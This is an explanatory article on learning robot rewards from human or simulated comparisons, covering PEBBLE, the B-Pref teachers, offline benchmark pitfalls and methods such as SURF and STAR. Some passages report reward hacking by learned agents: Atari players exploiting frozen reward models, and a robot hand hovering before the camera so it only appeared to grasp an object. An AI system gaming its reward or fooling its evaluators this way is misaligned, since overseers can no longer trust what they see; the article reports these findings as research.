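Suppose a reward model can use only the Walker's forward speed and how far its torso leans forward. In the first clips, the Walker is always falling. When it falls forward, it moves and leans forward, and when it falls backward, it does neither. The judge prefers the forward falls. A reward for speed explains these preferences, but so does a reward for leaning forward or any mixture of the two.

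As the policy improves, the two rewards diverge. A Walker can move fast while upright, and it can lean as far as possible by lying on its face, without going anywhere. If the reward model happens to have learned to reward leaning, the policy will learn to lie down. A single comparison between clips of these two behaviors would correct this, but nobody could have asked for it at the beginning, when there were no clips of walking.

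A real reward model has thousands of weights and can go wrong in many more ways. The clearest example in the 2017 paper comes from the video game Pong. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, the learner sometimes came to avoid losing points without trying to score, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same shots.

Even a reward model from a successful run can fail if nobody keeps correcting it. Ibarz and colleagues took such models for nine Atari games, froze them, and used them to train new players from scratch. This didn't work significantly better than learning the reward and the policy together in any game, and it worked much worse in three. In those three, the predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed, because the players had found loopholes. The researchers found persistent exploitation only with frozen models, which new comparisons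 can't correct.

Off-policy methods also have to update the rewards of their stored movement when the learned reward changes. PEBBLE, a 2021 method that uses fewer comparisons, recalculates them after each refit of the reward model.

The movement shown to the judge later in training also matters. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran PEBBLE on a simple task where a point must cross a square to reach a goal. Whether the program chose clips at random or by disagreement, most of them showed places the current policy no longer visited. Asking only about recent movement worked better. On locomotion tasks, performance dropped when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the whole history of movement instead.

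Hu and colleagues argue that this is why clever ways of choosing clips often do no better than choosing at random. The explanation fits off-policy methods, which keep a large store of old movement to choose from. It is less convincing for the 2017 robots, since that system took its candidate clips from recent movement and choosing them by disagreement still didn't reliably help.

### A backflip that nobody had written a reward for

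The benchmark robots already had a hand-written reward, so Christiano and colleagues also tried behaviours that had none, using the same settings and judging the clips themselves. The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons, and the HalfCheetah learned to run forward on one leg from 800. Each set of comparisons took less than an hour.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the Hopper went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. The team also wrote a backflip reward by hand, which took two hours:

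reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Motor power here is each motor's action multiplied by the speed of its joint, added up over the three motors. The formula produced backflips, but the team found them much less elegant than the ones it had taught by comparison. The formula rewards spinning, with extra for spinning high up, but it has no term for a clean landing, which a human judge can favour without having to define.

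The evidence for these behaviours is videos made by the same people who gave the feedback and judged the outcome, though a Hopper that repeatedly flips and lands on its foot is hard to mistake for anything else. A better reason for caution is that judges can reward only what they see. OpenAI also describes a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only looked like it was grasping the object. The team had to add lines to the picture to help the judges estimate depth.

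### What a high score shows

When a robot trained from comparisons gets a high true reward, a judge has conveyed a goal that somebody had already written down. Hand-written rewards also helped with the training. The program's answers came directly from the true reward, the contractors' instructions largely restated it, and the settings for TRPO came from experience with ordinary rewards. Someone teaching a new behaviour has less of this help.

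The hand-written score also may not match what people want. A HalfCheetah that runs on one leg because its judge asked for it may well score below one that runs normally. A high score can also go to a gait people don't want. *PEBBLE* reports that a Walker trained on the hand-written reward could reach the top score while using only one leg. Researchers still measure learned rewards against hand-written ones. In *MAPL*, policies for a four-legged robot, trained only on a language model's comparisons, did as well as or better than policies trained on expert-designed rewards in four environments.

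With offline learning, a high score may not depend on the reward at all. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, took standard datasets of recorded movement and replaced every reward with the dataset's average or with zero. They then trained policies with a common offline algorithm, three times for each case. These are some of the average returns:

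| Recorded movement | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, medium quality | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, random movement | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |

Shin and colleagues' algorithm copies the recorded behaviour when the reward is zero everywhere, so it performs decently if that behaviour is decent. A method that learned nothing from its comparisons could still look good on the first two datasets, so they ran their main tests on datasets where a meaningless reward clearly hurts performance, such as recordings of the HalfCheetah moving randomly.

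Early endings can also reveal the task in recorded data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two offline algorithms were trained on Hopper and Walker datasets in which longer runs tend to be better. They generally learned good policies even with wrong rewards, and in a few cases did better than with the true reward. Wrong rewards did lower performance on a HalfCheetah dataset where the surviving runs ranged from useless to excellent.

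A replacement for the hand-written reward should also be able to train another robot from scratch, as the hand-written one can. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on HalfCheetah. The researchers learned rewards from 2,000 comparisons, answered by a program, while the original policy trained for one to eight million time steps. They then froze each reward and used it to train new policies with random starting weights. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

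The longer the original policy had trained, the better it ran, but the worse new policies did when trained on the resulting reward model. In the longest training runs, nearly all the clips showed fast running, so the reward model was trained on few comparisons about how to get from flailing to running, which a new policy has to learn first. McKinney and colleagues think this explains the result. They argue that in such cases the method has learned a policy rather than a reward, and that the reward model was only an aid to training.

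This is in tension with the advice from Hu and colleagues to ask only about recent movement. Such questions help the policy being trained, but they may make the reward less useful for training a new policy from scratch. Anyone who just wants a robot that walks can keep the policy and discard the reward. The problem affects people who want to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of policy.

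Averaging several reward models may help. In a grid world where the learner had to stay inside a room, McKinney and colleagues found that a single reward model sometimes gave high rewards to places that were rare in its training data, and some of the new policies earned almost no true reward. When they averaged five models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Their HalfCheetah experiments appear to have used a single model, so the three-model average from 2017 might have worked better there.

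Later tests of retraining were more encouraging, though not on walking robots. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses preferences to correct an existing reward instead of learning one from scratch. New policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar management and a pandemic. But in the blood-sugar task, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the correction.

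## How are methods tested and compared?

In most published tests of these methods, a program called a *simulated teacher* compares the clips in place of a person. It adds up the true reward in each clip and bases its answer on the totals.

One reason is that human comparisons take a lot of time. At 50 to 85 minutes per 1,000 comparisons, a person would need 8 to 14 hours to label ten training runs of 1,000 comparisons each, and that would test only one method on one robot. The person would also have to stay available throughout training, because the later questions depend on what the policy has learned by then.

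The other reason to use a simulated teacher is that the reward that produced its answers can also score the result. When the teacher is a person, nobody can look up the reward they have in mind. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) taught a Walker to do the splits from 616 preferences, which took 40 minutes, and a Hopper to do a double backflip from 1,032. These behaviours have no true reward, so there is no score for another method to beat.

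Most early simulated teachers always chose the clip with the higher total reward. People aren't that reliable, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with a simulated teacher whose faults can be adjusted.

### The B-Pref teacher

For each pair, the program adds up the true reward in both clips and goes through four steps.

1. If both totals are below a skip threshold, it gives no answer and the learner drops the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
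2. Otherwise, if the totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, it draws an answer at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings, β and γ.
4. It reverses that answer with probability ε, which imitates pressing the wrong key.

The formula in step 3 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))), where G = Σ γ^(H−t) r(t)

Here H is the number of steps in the clip and r(t) is the true reward at step t. The *rationality* β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always picks the clip with the higher G. The discount γ gives the last step full weight and earlier steps less, the reverse of the usual discount, as if the teacher mostly remembered how the clip ended.

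The benchmark has six versions of this teacher. Oracle has no faults, and each of the others has one.

| Teacher | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | often wrong when the totals are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | refuses pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | tie threshold above 0 | calls near-equal clips a tie |
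| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | judges mostly by the end of the clip |

A 50-step clip of a DeepMind robot has a total reward between 0 and 50. The Stoc teacher picks the better of two clips 62% of the time when their totals differ by 0.5, and more than 99% of the time when they differ by 5. So it is close to guessing between two clips of a Walker lying on the floor, but it almost never prefers a fall to a good walk. The Mistake teacher gets 10% of the answers wrong in both cases.

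For the Myopic teacher, the first of 50 steps has a weight of 0.9 to the power 49, or about 0.006. The last seven steps carry just over half of the total weight, so a late stumble can outweigh a long stretch of good walking.

Rewards differ in size between robots and grow as a policy improves, so Lee and colleagues let the skip and tie thresholds grow too:

threshold = 0.1 × (current average return) × (clip length / episode length)

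If the policy averages a return of 400 over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 20 and the threshold is 2. The Equal teacher declares a tie when two clips' totals differ by less than 2. If the average return rises to 800, the threshold rises to 4.

Giving each teacher a single fault makes the effect of that fault easy to see, but a real judge may have several at once. All six also judge by summed reward, not by regret. (Not every oracle works this way: Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, also allow one that judges by Q-functions.)

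These teachers' errors also don't depend on what a clip looks like, except through its reward. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) argue in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that a non-expert may not notice that two clips are nearly the same, and will then answer unreliably where the Equal teacher would declare a tie. They add teachers that make more errors when the clips are similar or when the robot's torques differ greatly between them, and test these on Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped with 10% to 40% of the answers wrong.

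### Scoring a method

Lee and colleagues score locomotion by *normalised return*:

normalised return = (average true return after training on comparisons) / (average true return after training on the true reward)

A score of 1 means the comparisons worked as well as the hand-written reward. The score depends on how well the reference policy did. A return of 720 gives a score of 0.80 if the reference reached 900, but 0.96 if the reference reached only 750.

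Runs of the same method can differ a lot, so the benchmark repeats each test ten times and reports the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If eight runs score 0.05, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, the one failed run pulls the ordinary mean down to 0.76. The interquartile mean, the average of the middle four scores, is 0.85.

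This makes the score less sensitive to one unlucky run. But a method could also fail in a quarter of its runs without lowering its score, which matters to someone who is willing to teach a robot only once. Lee and colleagues also publish the ordinary mean and the median.

### Results on the Walker and the Quadruped

The benchmark has two robot-arm tasks and two walking tasks, which use DeepMind's Walker and Quadruped. On the walking tasks, the teacher compared 50-step clips. It had a budget of 500 to 2,000 questions, which it answered in ten batches.

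Lee and colleagues compared two methods, Preference PPO and PEBBLE. Preference PPO is the 2017 method with PPO in place of TRPO. PEBBLE lets the robot explore before people compare any clips, and then learns off-policy. PEBBLE did better on most of the four tasks, and its lead was especially large on the robot-arm tasks.

PEBBLE and Preference PPO both used the exploration phase and chose their questions by disagreement, so neither explains PEBBLE's lead. Off-policy learning is the most likely reason, though the methods also differed in other ways. On the walking tasks, for example, PEBBLE used networks with two layers of 1,024 units, while Preference PPO used three layers of 256. The researchers also tuned each algorithm's settings separately for each task, which nobody could do in the same way for a new behaviour that has no true reward.

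Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but often badly with Mistake and Stoc, which sometimes give wrong answers. Stoc causes trouble even though it follows exactly the formula that the reward model assumes. With unlimited answers, the learner could work out from Stoc's errors how far apart two clips are. With only a thousand or so, it rarely sees enough answers about similar pairs to do this, so a wrong answer mostly misleads it.

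One attempted remedy was to soften the answers by training the reward model towards a 95% chance of the chosen clip instead of 100%. This barely helped PEBBLE on the Walker with the Mistake teacher and 500 questions. Lee and colleagues describe softening as following the 2017 work, but the 2017 formula uses a different method, a 10% allowance for careless answers. That allowance almost cancels the effect of an answer that contradicts a confident prediction, while the same answer, if softened, still pushes the scores at about 95% of full strength. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the original allowance works.

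**Ties and skips.** On the Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers led to better walking than the Oracle, even though the Oracle never makes a mistake. Lee and colleagues don't explain this. A likely reason for the Equal teacher's advantage is that the Oracle has to choose even when two clips' totals are almost equal, and the learner treats that choice like a choice between walking and falling. A tie is more informative because it trains the learner to give the two clips similar scores. This explanation doesn't cover the Skip teacher, which drops pairs in which both clips are poor, whether or not they are similar.

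**Choosing clip pairs.** On the Quadruped, PEBBLE learned best from pairs for which the predicted preference was uncertain, either because three reward models made different predictions or because one model's prediction was close to 50-50. Choosing pairs to cover as many different movements as possible worked no better than choosing at random and took longer. The Equal teacher rated more of the uncertain pairs as ties, but they still led to higher returns.

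Christiano and colleagues, and later Ibarz and colleagues, had found no reliable benefit from choosing clips by disagreement. The Quadruped result shows that this can help, but that result comes from one robot and one method.

In PEBBLE's usual schedule, every batch has the same number of questions. Lee and colleagues also tried starting with twice as many and then asking fewer, and starting with half as many and then asking more. Neither change made much difference on most tasks, so the exact schedule seems unimportant. But asking every question at the start had failed badly in 2017, so it seems important to keep asking during training.

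### Protocols in use

Researchers still use the benchmark's settings. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) trains DeepMind's Walker with 500 answers from a teacher that makes no mistakes and declares ties. The tie setting is 0.1, as in the Equal teacher.

Offline studies more often use D4RL, a 2020 collection of recorded movement from Gym robots. Its *medium* datasets come from a partly trained policy, and its *expert* datasets from a good one. *Medium-expert* mixes the two, and *medium-replay* contains everything the partly trained policy did while it was learning. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses medium-expert and medium-replay datasets, with a published set of at most 500 comparisons for each. People labeled the comparisons for the Hopper's medium-replay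 data, and a program labeled the rest. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests on D4RL with human answers at several error rates. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) offers more human answers, with crowdsourced feedback on 30 tasks.

Two other groups made offline tests from DeepMind's robots instead: Choi, Jung and colleagues in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and Yang, Hsu and colleagues in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026). *Sign-SZPO* (2025) uses the newest Gymnasium versions of HalfCheetah and Hopper and has 101 simulated judges vote on each pair.

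| Protocol | Typical budget | Source of answers | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym robots, fixed-length episodes, online (Christiano and colleagues) | 350 to 1,400 | people or a program | true return |
| DeepMind robots, online (Lee and colleagues) | 500 to 2,000 | a program, with or without faults | return out of 1,000, or normalised return |
| D4RL recordings, offline (*Similarity as Reward Alignment*) | often up to 500 | people or a program | 0 for a random policy, 100 for an expert |
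| DeepMind recordings, offline (Choi and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | 500 or 2,000 | a program that allows ties | return out of 1,000 |
| Newer Gymnasium robots, online (*Sign-SZPO*) | 101 answers per pair | 101 simulated judges | true return |

Published scores can't be used directly to rank the methods because they are on different scales. Suppose a random policy gets a return of 20, an expert gets 1,000, training on the true reward gets 600, and training on comparisons gets 550. The normalised return is 550/600, or 0.92. Shin and colleagues set a random policy to 0 and training on the true reward to 100, so the same result would score 91 on their scale. D4RL sets a random policy to 0 and an expert to 100, so it would score 54 there.

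Scores also depend on the learning algorithm, so converting the scales wouldn't be enough to compare methods. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports D4RL scores for several ways of learning from preferences, each combined with three offline algorithms. On the Walker's medium-replay data, the scores range from 60 to 82 with IQL and from 24 to 86 with TD3BC. A low score could therefore come from a poor reward or from an algorithm that works poorly with that reward.

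Even the number of comparisons can mislead, because studies collect them differently. *Sign-SZPO* uses 101 answers for each pair. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a person compares groups of clips, so one judgment produces several preferences. It is therefore safest to compare methods within a single study that gave every method the same robot, data, teacher and budget.

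### Would a useless reward pass the test?

Even a careful study can rank methods wrongly if policies score about the same on its test whatever reward they are trained with. Shin and colleagues raised this objection when they found that offline training on some D4RL datasets worked about as well with a constant reward as with the true one. They also learned rewards from comparisons, using five ways of choosing which clips to compare, and trained policies on each learned reward. The table compares those policies' scores with the scores for uninformative rewards, on a scale where the true reward gets 100 and a random policy gets 0.

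| Recorded movement | Learned rewards, lowest to highest | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 94 to 103 | 97 | 95 |
| Hopper, medium | 89 to 94 | 104 | 83 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 84 to 114 | 80 | 80 |

A constant reward scores 97 on the HalfCheetah's medium data, so a score of 97 there doesn't show that a learned reward is almost perfect. On the Hopper's medium data, the constant reward scored higher than every learned reward. All five learned rewards scored higher than both uninformative rewards only on the random data.

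Shin and colleagues kept a dataset for their main tests if uninformative rewards lowered the score by at least about 20%. Of the ten HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets, only the random HalfCheetah dataset qualified, and only just. It also isn't a very good test of running, since even the true reward led to a return of only 11.

However, this objection rests mainly on one offline algorithm, AWR, which did not always make good use of the true reward. With that reward, it reached a return of only 468 on the HalfCheetah's expert recordings, far less than on the medium ones. Switching to a wrong reward won't hurt performance much if the algorithm wasn't benefiting from the true one.

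*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* provides stronger evidence, testing five algorithms on all 15 D4RL datasets for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with ten runs of each test. It also explains the effect. Offline algorithms can't try out actions, so most of them are *pessimistic*, meaning that they treat anything the recordings don't cover as bad. Recordings of the Hopper stop when it falls, so a pessimistic algorithm avoids falling whatever the reward. In the Hopper's medium data, the longest runs are also the best, so avoiding a fall is most of the task, and even training on the true reward multiplied by −1 can produce a decent policy.

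Some datasets test rewards better than others. The medium-replay recordings of Hopper and Walker2d contain many different ways of staying upright, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true one. Expert recordings are nearly useless as tests, because a policy that stays close to them will perform well whatever the reward. The algorithm matters too. IQL, which many preference studies use, sometimes did well with wrong rewards, while another algorithm, CQL, failed almost completely with them on Walker2d.

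By this standard, the medium-replay D4RL data in the June 2026 study of video-based optimal transport is more useful than the medium-expert data. The IQL scores in *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* all fall between 109 and 112 on the Walker's medium-expert data, which is too narrow a range to rank the methods. The medium-replay scores range from 60 to 82.

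One of several replies to the objection is to keep D4RL and add a second score. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* also measures how closely the learned reward correlates with the true one, which tests the reward without involving an offline algorithm. But if the learned numbers are closer to advantages than to rewards, as Knox and colleagues suggest they may be, they could correlate poorly with the true reward even when they produce an excellent policy.

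Another response is to change the recordings. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* mixes random, medium and expert D4RL movement in the ratio 1:2:2, although its judges label single clips good or bad instead of comparing them. Choi and colleagues recorded new data on DeepMind's robots because policies trained on wrong rewards could still score well on D4RL. They used 500 comparisons to test an ordinary reward model against their method, LiRE, which sorts clips into ranked lists. Both used IQL and the same modified form of the Bradley-Terry formula.

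| Task | True reward | Ordinary reward model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 840 | 677 | 822 |
| Hopper, hopping | 158 | 54 | 99 |
| Humanoid, walking | 251 | 84 | 104 |

A better reward can still raise returns in these tests. But returns on Hopper and Humanoid are low even with the true reward, so those two tasks measure whether a robot learns to move at all more than how well it moves.

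Yang and colleagues used recordings of robots that had explored without any task, and gave each method 2,000 comparisons. On the Walker's walking task, five earlier methods scored between 199 and 220, and the new method scored 962. The earlier methods were also within about 11% of each other at standing, running and flipping, although they work in different ways. Their rewards may have been equally poor, or their policy learning may have been unable to use such recordings with any reward. Training their policies on the true reward would help to tell which, but the main comparison doesn't include that test.

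A further experiment suggests that most of the new method's lead comes from its first stage rather than from how it learns from comparisons. In that stage, the method learns from the recordings which movements lead to which others, without using rewards or comparisons. When Yang and colleagues combined this stage with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, the average score over the four Walker tasks was 601. Their full method scored 795 in the same experiment, while the best earlier method had averaged 254.

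New recordings are not the only way to check a test. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the same algorithm on the same data with rewards that are zero, random and negated, and suggests a number for how much the data gives away:

estimated bias = (best possible return) / (best possible return − lowest return from the three wrong rewards)

If the best possible return is 1,000 and the worst of the three wrong rewards still yields 800, the estimate is 5. If the worst yields only 100, the estimate is about 1.1, and a high score on that dataset is much better evidence that a method has learned from the comparisons.

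## How can the number of comparisons be reduced?

A person who takes three to five seconds per comparison needs one to two hours for 1,400 comparisons and five to eight minutes for 100. In 2021, DeepMind's Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped did as well when trained on 1,400 comparisons as when trained on the true reward. Papers from 2025 use only 100 or 200 comparisons for the Walker and the Cheetah, and their best methods achieve most of the performance reached with the true reward.

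Researchers can reduce the number of comparisons mainly by showing the judge more useful clips and training more thoroughly on each answer. They can also start from a reward written by a language model, which a later section covers.

### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced the method that nearly all of this work builds on. It kept the reward model of the 2017 system but changed what happens before the first comparison and how old movement data is handled afterwards.

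A robot with a random policy flops about on the floor. A judge can hardly rank two clips of flopping, and the answers teach the reward model little about walking. PEBBLE therefore asks no questions for the first 10,000 time steps, or ten episodes, and trains the policy on a reward for novelty instead:

novelty reward = log(distance from this state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

The neighbours are the states that the robot has visited so far, k is a small whole number, and the distance is the ordinary distance between two lists of sensor readings. The reward is −2.3 if the k-th nearest neighbour is 0.1 away and 0.7 if it is 2 away, though the program also rescales these numbers as it goes. A pose that the robot keeps returning to gains close neighbours and earns less reward each time, so the policy moves on to other poses. This makes the first clips that the judge sees more varied and easier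 to tell apart, although it doesn't teach the Walker to walk.

Next, to choose pairs of clips, the program draws a large batch of candidates and keeps those whose predicted answer is closest to 50-50. These include pairs that all three reward models rate 50-50, which the 2017 rule would skip. Such a pair can be a good choice if the models have yet to learn what makes one clip better, but a poor one if the clips are equally good.

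PEBBLE's policy learner is SAC, which is off-policy. It stores every *transition*, meaning a state, the action taken there, the state that followed and the reward. From these it trains a network to estimate Q, the return to expect after an action. Leaving out a bonus that SAC pays for random actions, each stored transition gives the network this target:

target for Q(s, a) = reward + γ × V(next state)

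Each stored reward comes from the reward model, which keeps changing. Suppose the Walker lurches forward onto one foot early in training, and the reward model gives that step 0.2. Later the judge prefers several clips in which such lurches are turning into strides, and the refitted model gives the same state and action 0.7. PEBBLE then recalculates every stored reward, so this transition's reward becomes 0.7, while its state, action and next state stay the same. If the next state has a value of 20 and γ is 0.99, the target for Q rises from 20.0 to 20.5.

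The half-point gain can add up, because the rewards for later steps may have risen too. If every later step also gains 0.5, the value of the next state eventually rises by up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.99), or 50. Relabelling corrects the policy using movement it has already made, without any new simulation or answers. Without relabelling, the store would contain nearly identical lurches, some with a reward of 0.2 and some with 0.7, and the estimate of Q would fall somewhere in between.

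### What PEBBLE achieved

Lee, Smith and Abbeel trained the Walker and the Quadruped to walk and the Cheetah to run, using a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. They gave PEBBLE 400, 700 or 1,400 comparisons of 50-step clips, and Preference PPO 1,400 or 2,100. Each result is an average of ten runs. On the Walker, the 1,400 comparisons came in ten batches of 140, with 20,000 time steps between batches.

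With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE reached the same returns as SAC trained on the true reward, but Preference PPO didn't reach the returns of PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100. Comparing each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward is fairest, because SAC and PPO don't learn equally well from that reward. Exploring before asking for the first comparison also improved Preference PPO on the Walker and the Quadruped, so the benefit of exploring first doesn't depend on SAC.

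PEBBLE matched the true reward with 1,400 comparisons, twice the 700 per task that people answered for Christiano and colleagues in 2017. But Christiano and colleagues used Gym's robots and PEBBLE used different ones, so the two counts are weak evidence of which method needs fewer answers.

The team then tested the method on the Quadruped with parts removed, again using 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and exploring first improved it further. Choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing pairs at random on the Quadruped, as the B-Pref benchmark also found, but made no difference on the Walker or the Cheetah. These two easier robots seem to learn about as much from any reasonable set of clips.

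Lee and colleagues also judged one-second clips themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught the Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200 answers and the Hopper to do a backflip with 50, far fewer than the 900 used for the 2017 backflip. The evidence for both backflips is video, and some of the difference may come from the robot, the judges or how good a flip they accepted.

The researchers' most useful example may be the Walker that earned the maximum score on the hand-written reward while walking on one leg. They used 200 human answers to train it to walk on both. The hand-written reward can't measure this improvement because it already gave the one-legged gait the maximum score.

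### Getting more out of each answer

After 100 comparisons, a reward model has been trained on at most 200 clips, while the program has stored hundreds of thousands of time steps that nobody has judged. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model itself to label some of this movement.

SURF draws pairs of clips at random from the store and predicts the judge's answer for each. If the predicted answer has a probability of at least 99%, SURF uses it as a *pseudo-label* and trains on it along with the real answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% probability means that one clip leads by 4.6 points. The Cheetah needed a stricter threshold of 99.9%, or 6.9 points. With a limit of 100 comparisons, asked ten at a time, SURF draws about 1,000 unjudged pairs after each batch and keeps those that meet the threshold.

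SURF's other technique, *cropping*, partly explains why a reward model can learn from its own predictions. The model predicts the answer from two 60-step clips but trains on a shorter piece of each, 45 to 55 steps long. The pieces start at different points but have the same length, because a longer piece could score higher just by having more steps to add up. The model may be less sure about the pieces than about the full clips, and training then teaches it to rank the pieces the same way as the clips. SURF also crops the clips that the judge has compared, so one answer yields many slightly different examples.

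Both techniques can produce wrong labels. If the judge rejected a clip because the Walker stumbled in the last ten steps, a crop may leave out the stumble but keep the verdict. Pseudo-labels contain no new information about what the judge wants. If the reward model wrongly scores leaning forward as walking, it may do so with very high confidence, and its pseudo-labels will then repeat the error.

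In tests by Park and colleagues, SURF did much better than PEBBLE on the Walker, the Cheetah and the Quadruped when both had the same number of comparisons, either 100 or 1,000, over five runs each. On the Walker with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and using both helped most. The gain was largest with 50 or 100 comparisons and shrank with more. SURF also worked from camera images instead of joint angles and speeds. From images and 200 comparisons, the Walker did about as well as an image-based learner with the true reward.

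*Meta-Reward-Net*, which Runze Liu, Fengshuo Bai and two colleagues published in 2022, changes the criterion for training the reward model. PEBBLE trains its reward model only to predict the judge's answers. When there are few answers, many different reward models predict them equally well, and some of these are much harder to learn from than others. The policy also follows the rewards only indirectly, because it picks actions by their estimated Q-values.

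Meta-Reward-Net therefore updates the Q-network with the current rewards and checks how well the updated network ranks the clips the judge has compared. It then adjusts the reward model in the direction that would have improved this ranking. This is called *bi-level optimisation* because one learning problem (the reward) contains another (the Q-network).

### Stopping the reward model from becoming too sure

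*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) addresses two errors that get worse when there are few human comparisons.

The first problem is overconfidence in the reward model. The cross-entropy loss is 0.05 when the model scores the preferred clip 3 points higher than the other, and 0.00005 when it scores it 10 points higher. Because a larger gap always lowers the loss a little, training keeps widening it, although the judge never said how much better the preferred clip was. In these methods each step's reward lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between two 50-step clips could grow to 100.

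STAR replaces the judge's 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε, where ε is usually 0.05. The gradient for the preferred clip's score, formerly P − 1, becomes P − 0.95. It reaches zero when P is 0.95, which happens at a gap of

log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

Bai and colleagues' *preference margin regularisation* sets a fixed margin between the two clips' scores. If the scores differ by more than this margin, training pulls them back together. In the B-Pref benchmark, the same technique barely helped against wrong answers. Bai and colleagues used a simulated teacher that made no mistakes, and their purpose was to keep the reward model from overfitting to a few correct answers.

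The other error is in the Q-network. SAC and similar algorithms look for the action with the highest estimated return, and an action the robot has hardly tried may have the highest estimate only because the estimate is wrong. STAR trains a second, more cautious Q-network that considers only actions in the store, and penalises the policy for straying from the actions this network rates highly. On the Cheetah, SURF overestimated its returns by 32%, Meta-Reward-Net by 25% and STAR by 7%.

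Bai and colleagues removed each part in turn on the Cheetah, with 100 comparisons:

| Version of STAR | Return on the Cheetah |
|---|---|
| neither part | 492 |
| margin only | 580 |
| cautious policy only | 609 |
| both | 714 |

The margin changes one line of the loss and adds 88 points, or 105 when the policy part is already there, so it is well worth the effort. It also seems to matter most when there are few comparisons. Tasks with fewer comparisons worked best with a larger ε, though a very large ε did harm.

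The same paper gives the clearest test of methods that use the same number of comparisons. Each method had 100 comparisons on the Cheetah, 200 on the Walker and 1,000 on the Quadruped. Each score is the method's return as a share of the return that SAC reached with the true reward, averaged over the three robots, with five runs per robot.

| Method | Share of SAC's return |
|---|---|
| SURF | 55% |
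| PEBBLE | 70% |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 78% |
| STAR | 88% |

Bai and colleagues report that STAR improved on Meta-Reward-Net by 34.8%, but that figure includes three robot-arm tasks on which STAR's lead was much larger. On the walking robots alone, the improvement was about 13%.

### Finding better clips to compare

All the methods so far depend on what the robot happens to do, because the judge can compare only movement that exists. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, pay the robot to go where the reward is still unclear. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models and gives the policy

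reward = average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

If the three models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a step, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. If they all predict 0.5, the standard deviation is zero. The robot therefore receives a slightly higher reward for the step on which the models disagree, and clips of such steps reach the judge, whose comparisons can resolve the disagreement. The bonus is small, since β starts at 0.05, and it fades during training so that the policy is increasingly trained on the learned reward alone.

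PEBBLE's novelty reward favours any unfamiliar pose, including useless ones, while RUNE favours only poses that the reward models disagree about. Liang and colleagues found that RUNE's approach worked better than three other kinds of exploration bonus, but their main tests all used robot arms, so the results provide little evidence about walking.

Hu and colleagues found that questions about movement from earlier in training help less, so their method, QPA, asks only about clips from the latest ten episodes. After 500 episodes, a random draw from PEBBLE's full store would take just 2% of its clips from those ten.

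QPA also focuses the Q-network's training on the same movement. Half of each training batch comes from the latest ten episodes and half from the whole store, so the network learns most about the states for which the reward model has just been corrected. QPA also uses SURF's cropping to make many training examples from each answer. It has only one reward model and picks clips for comparison at random from the recent episodes.

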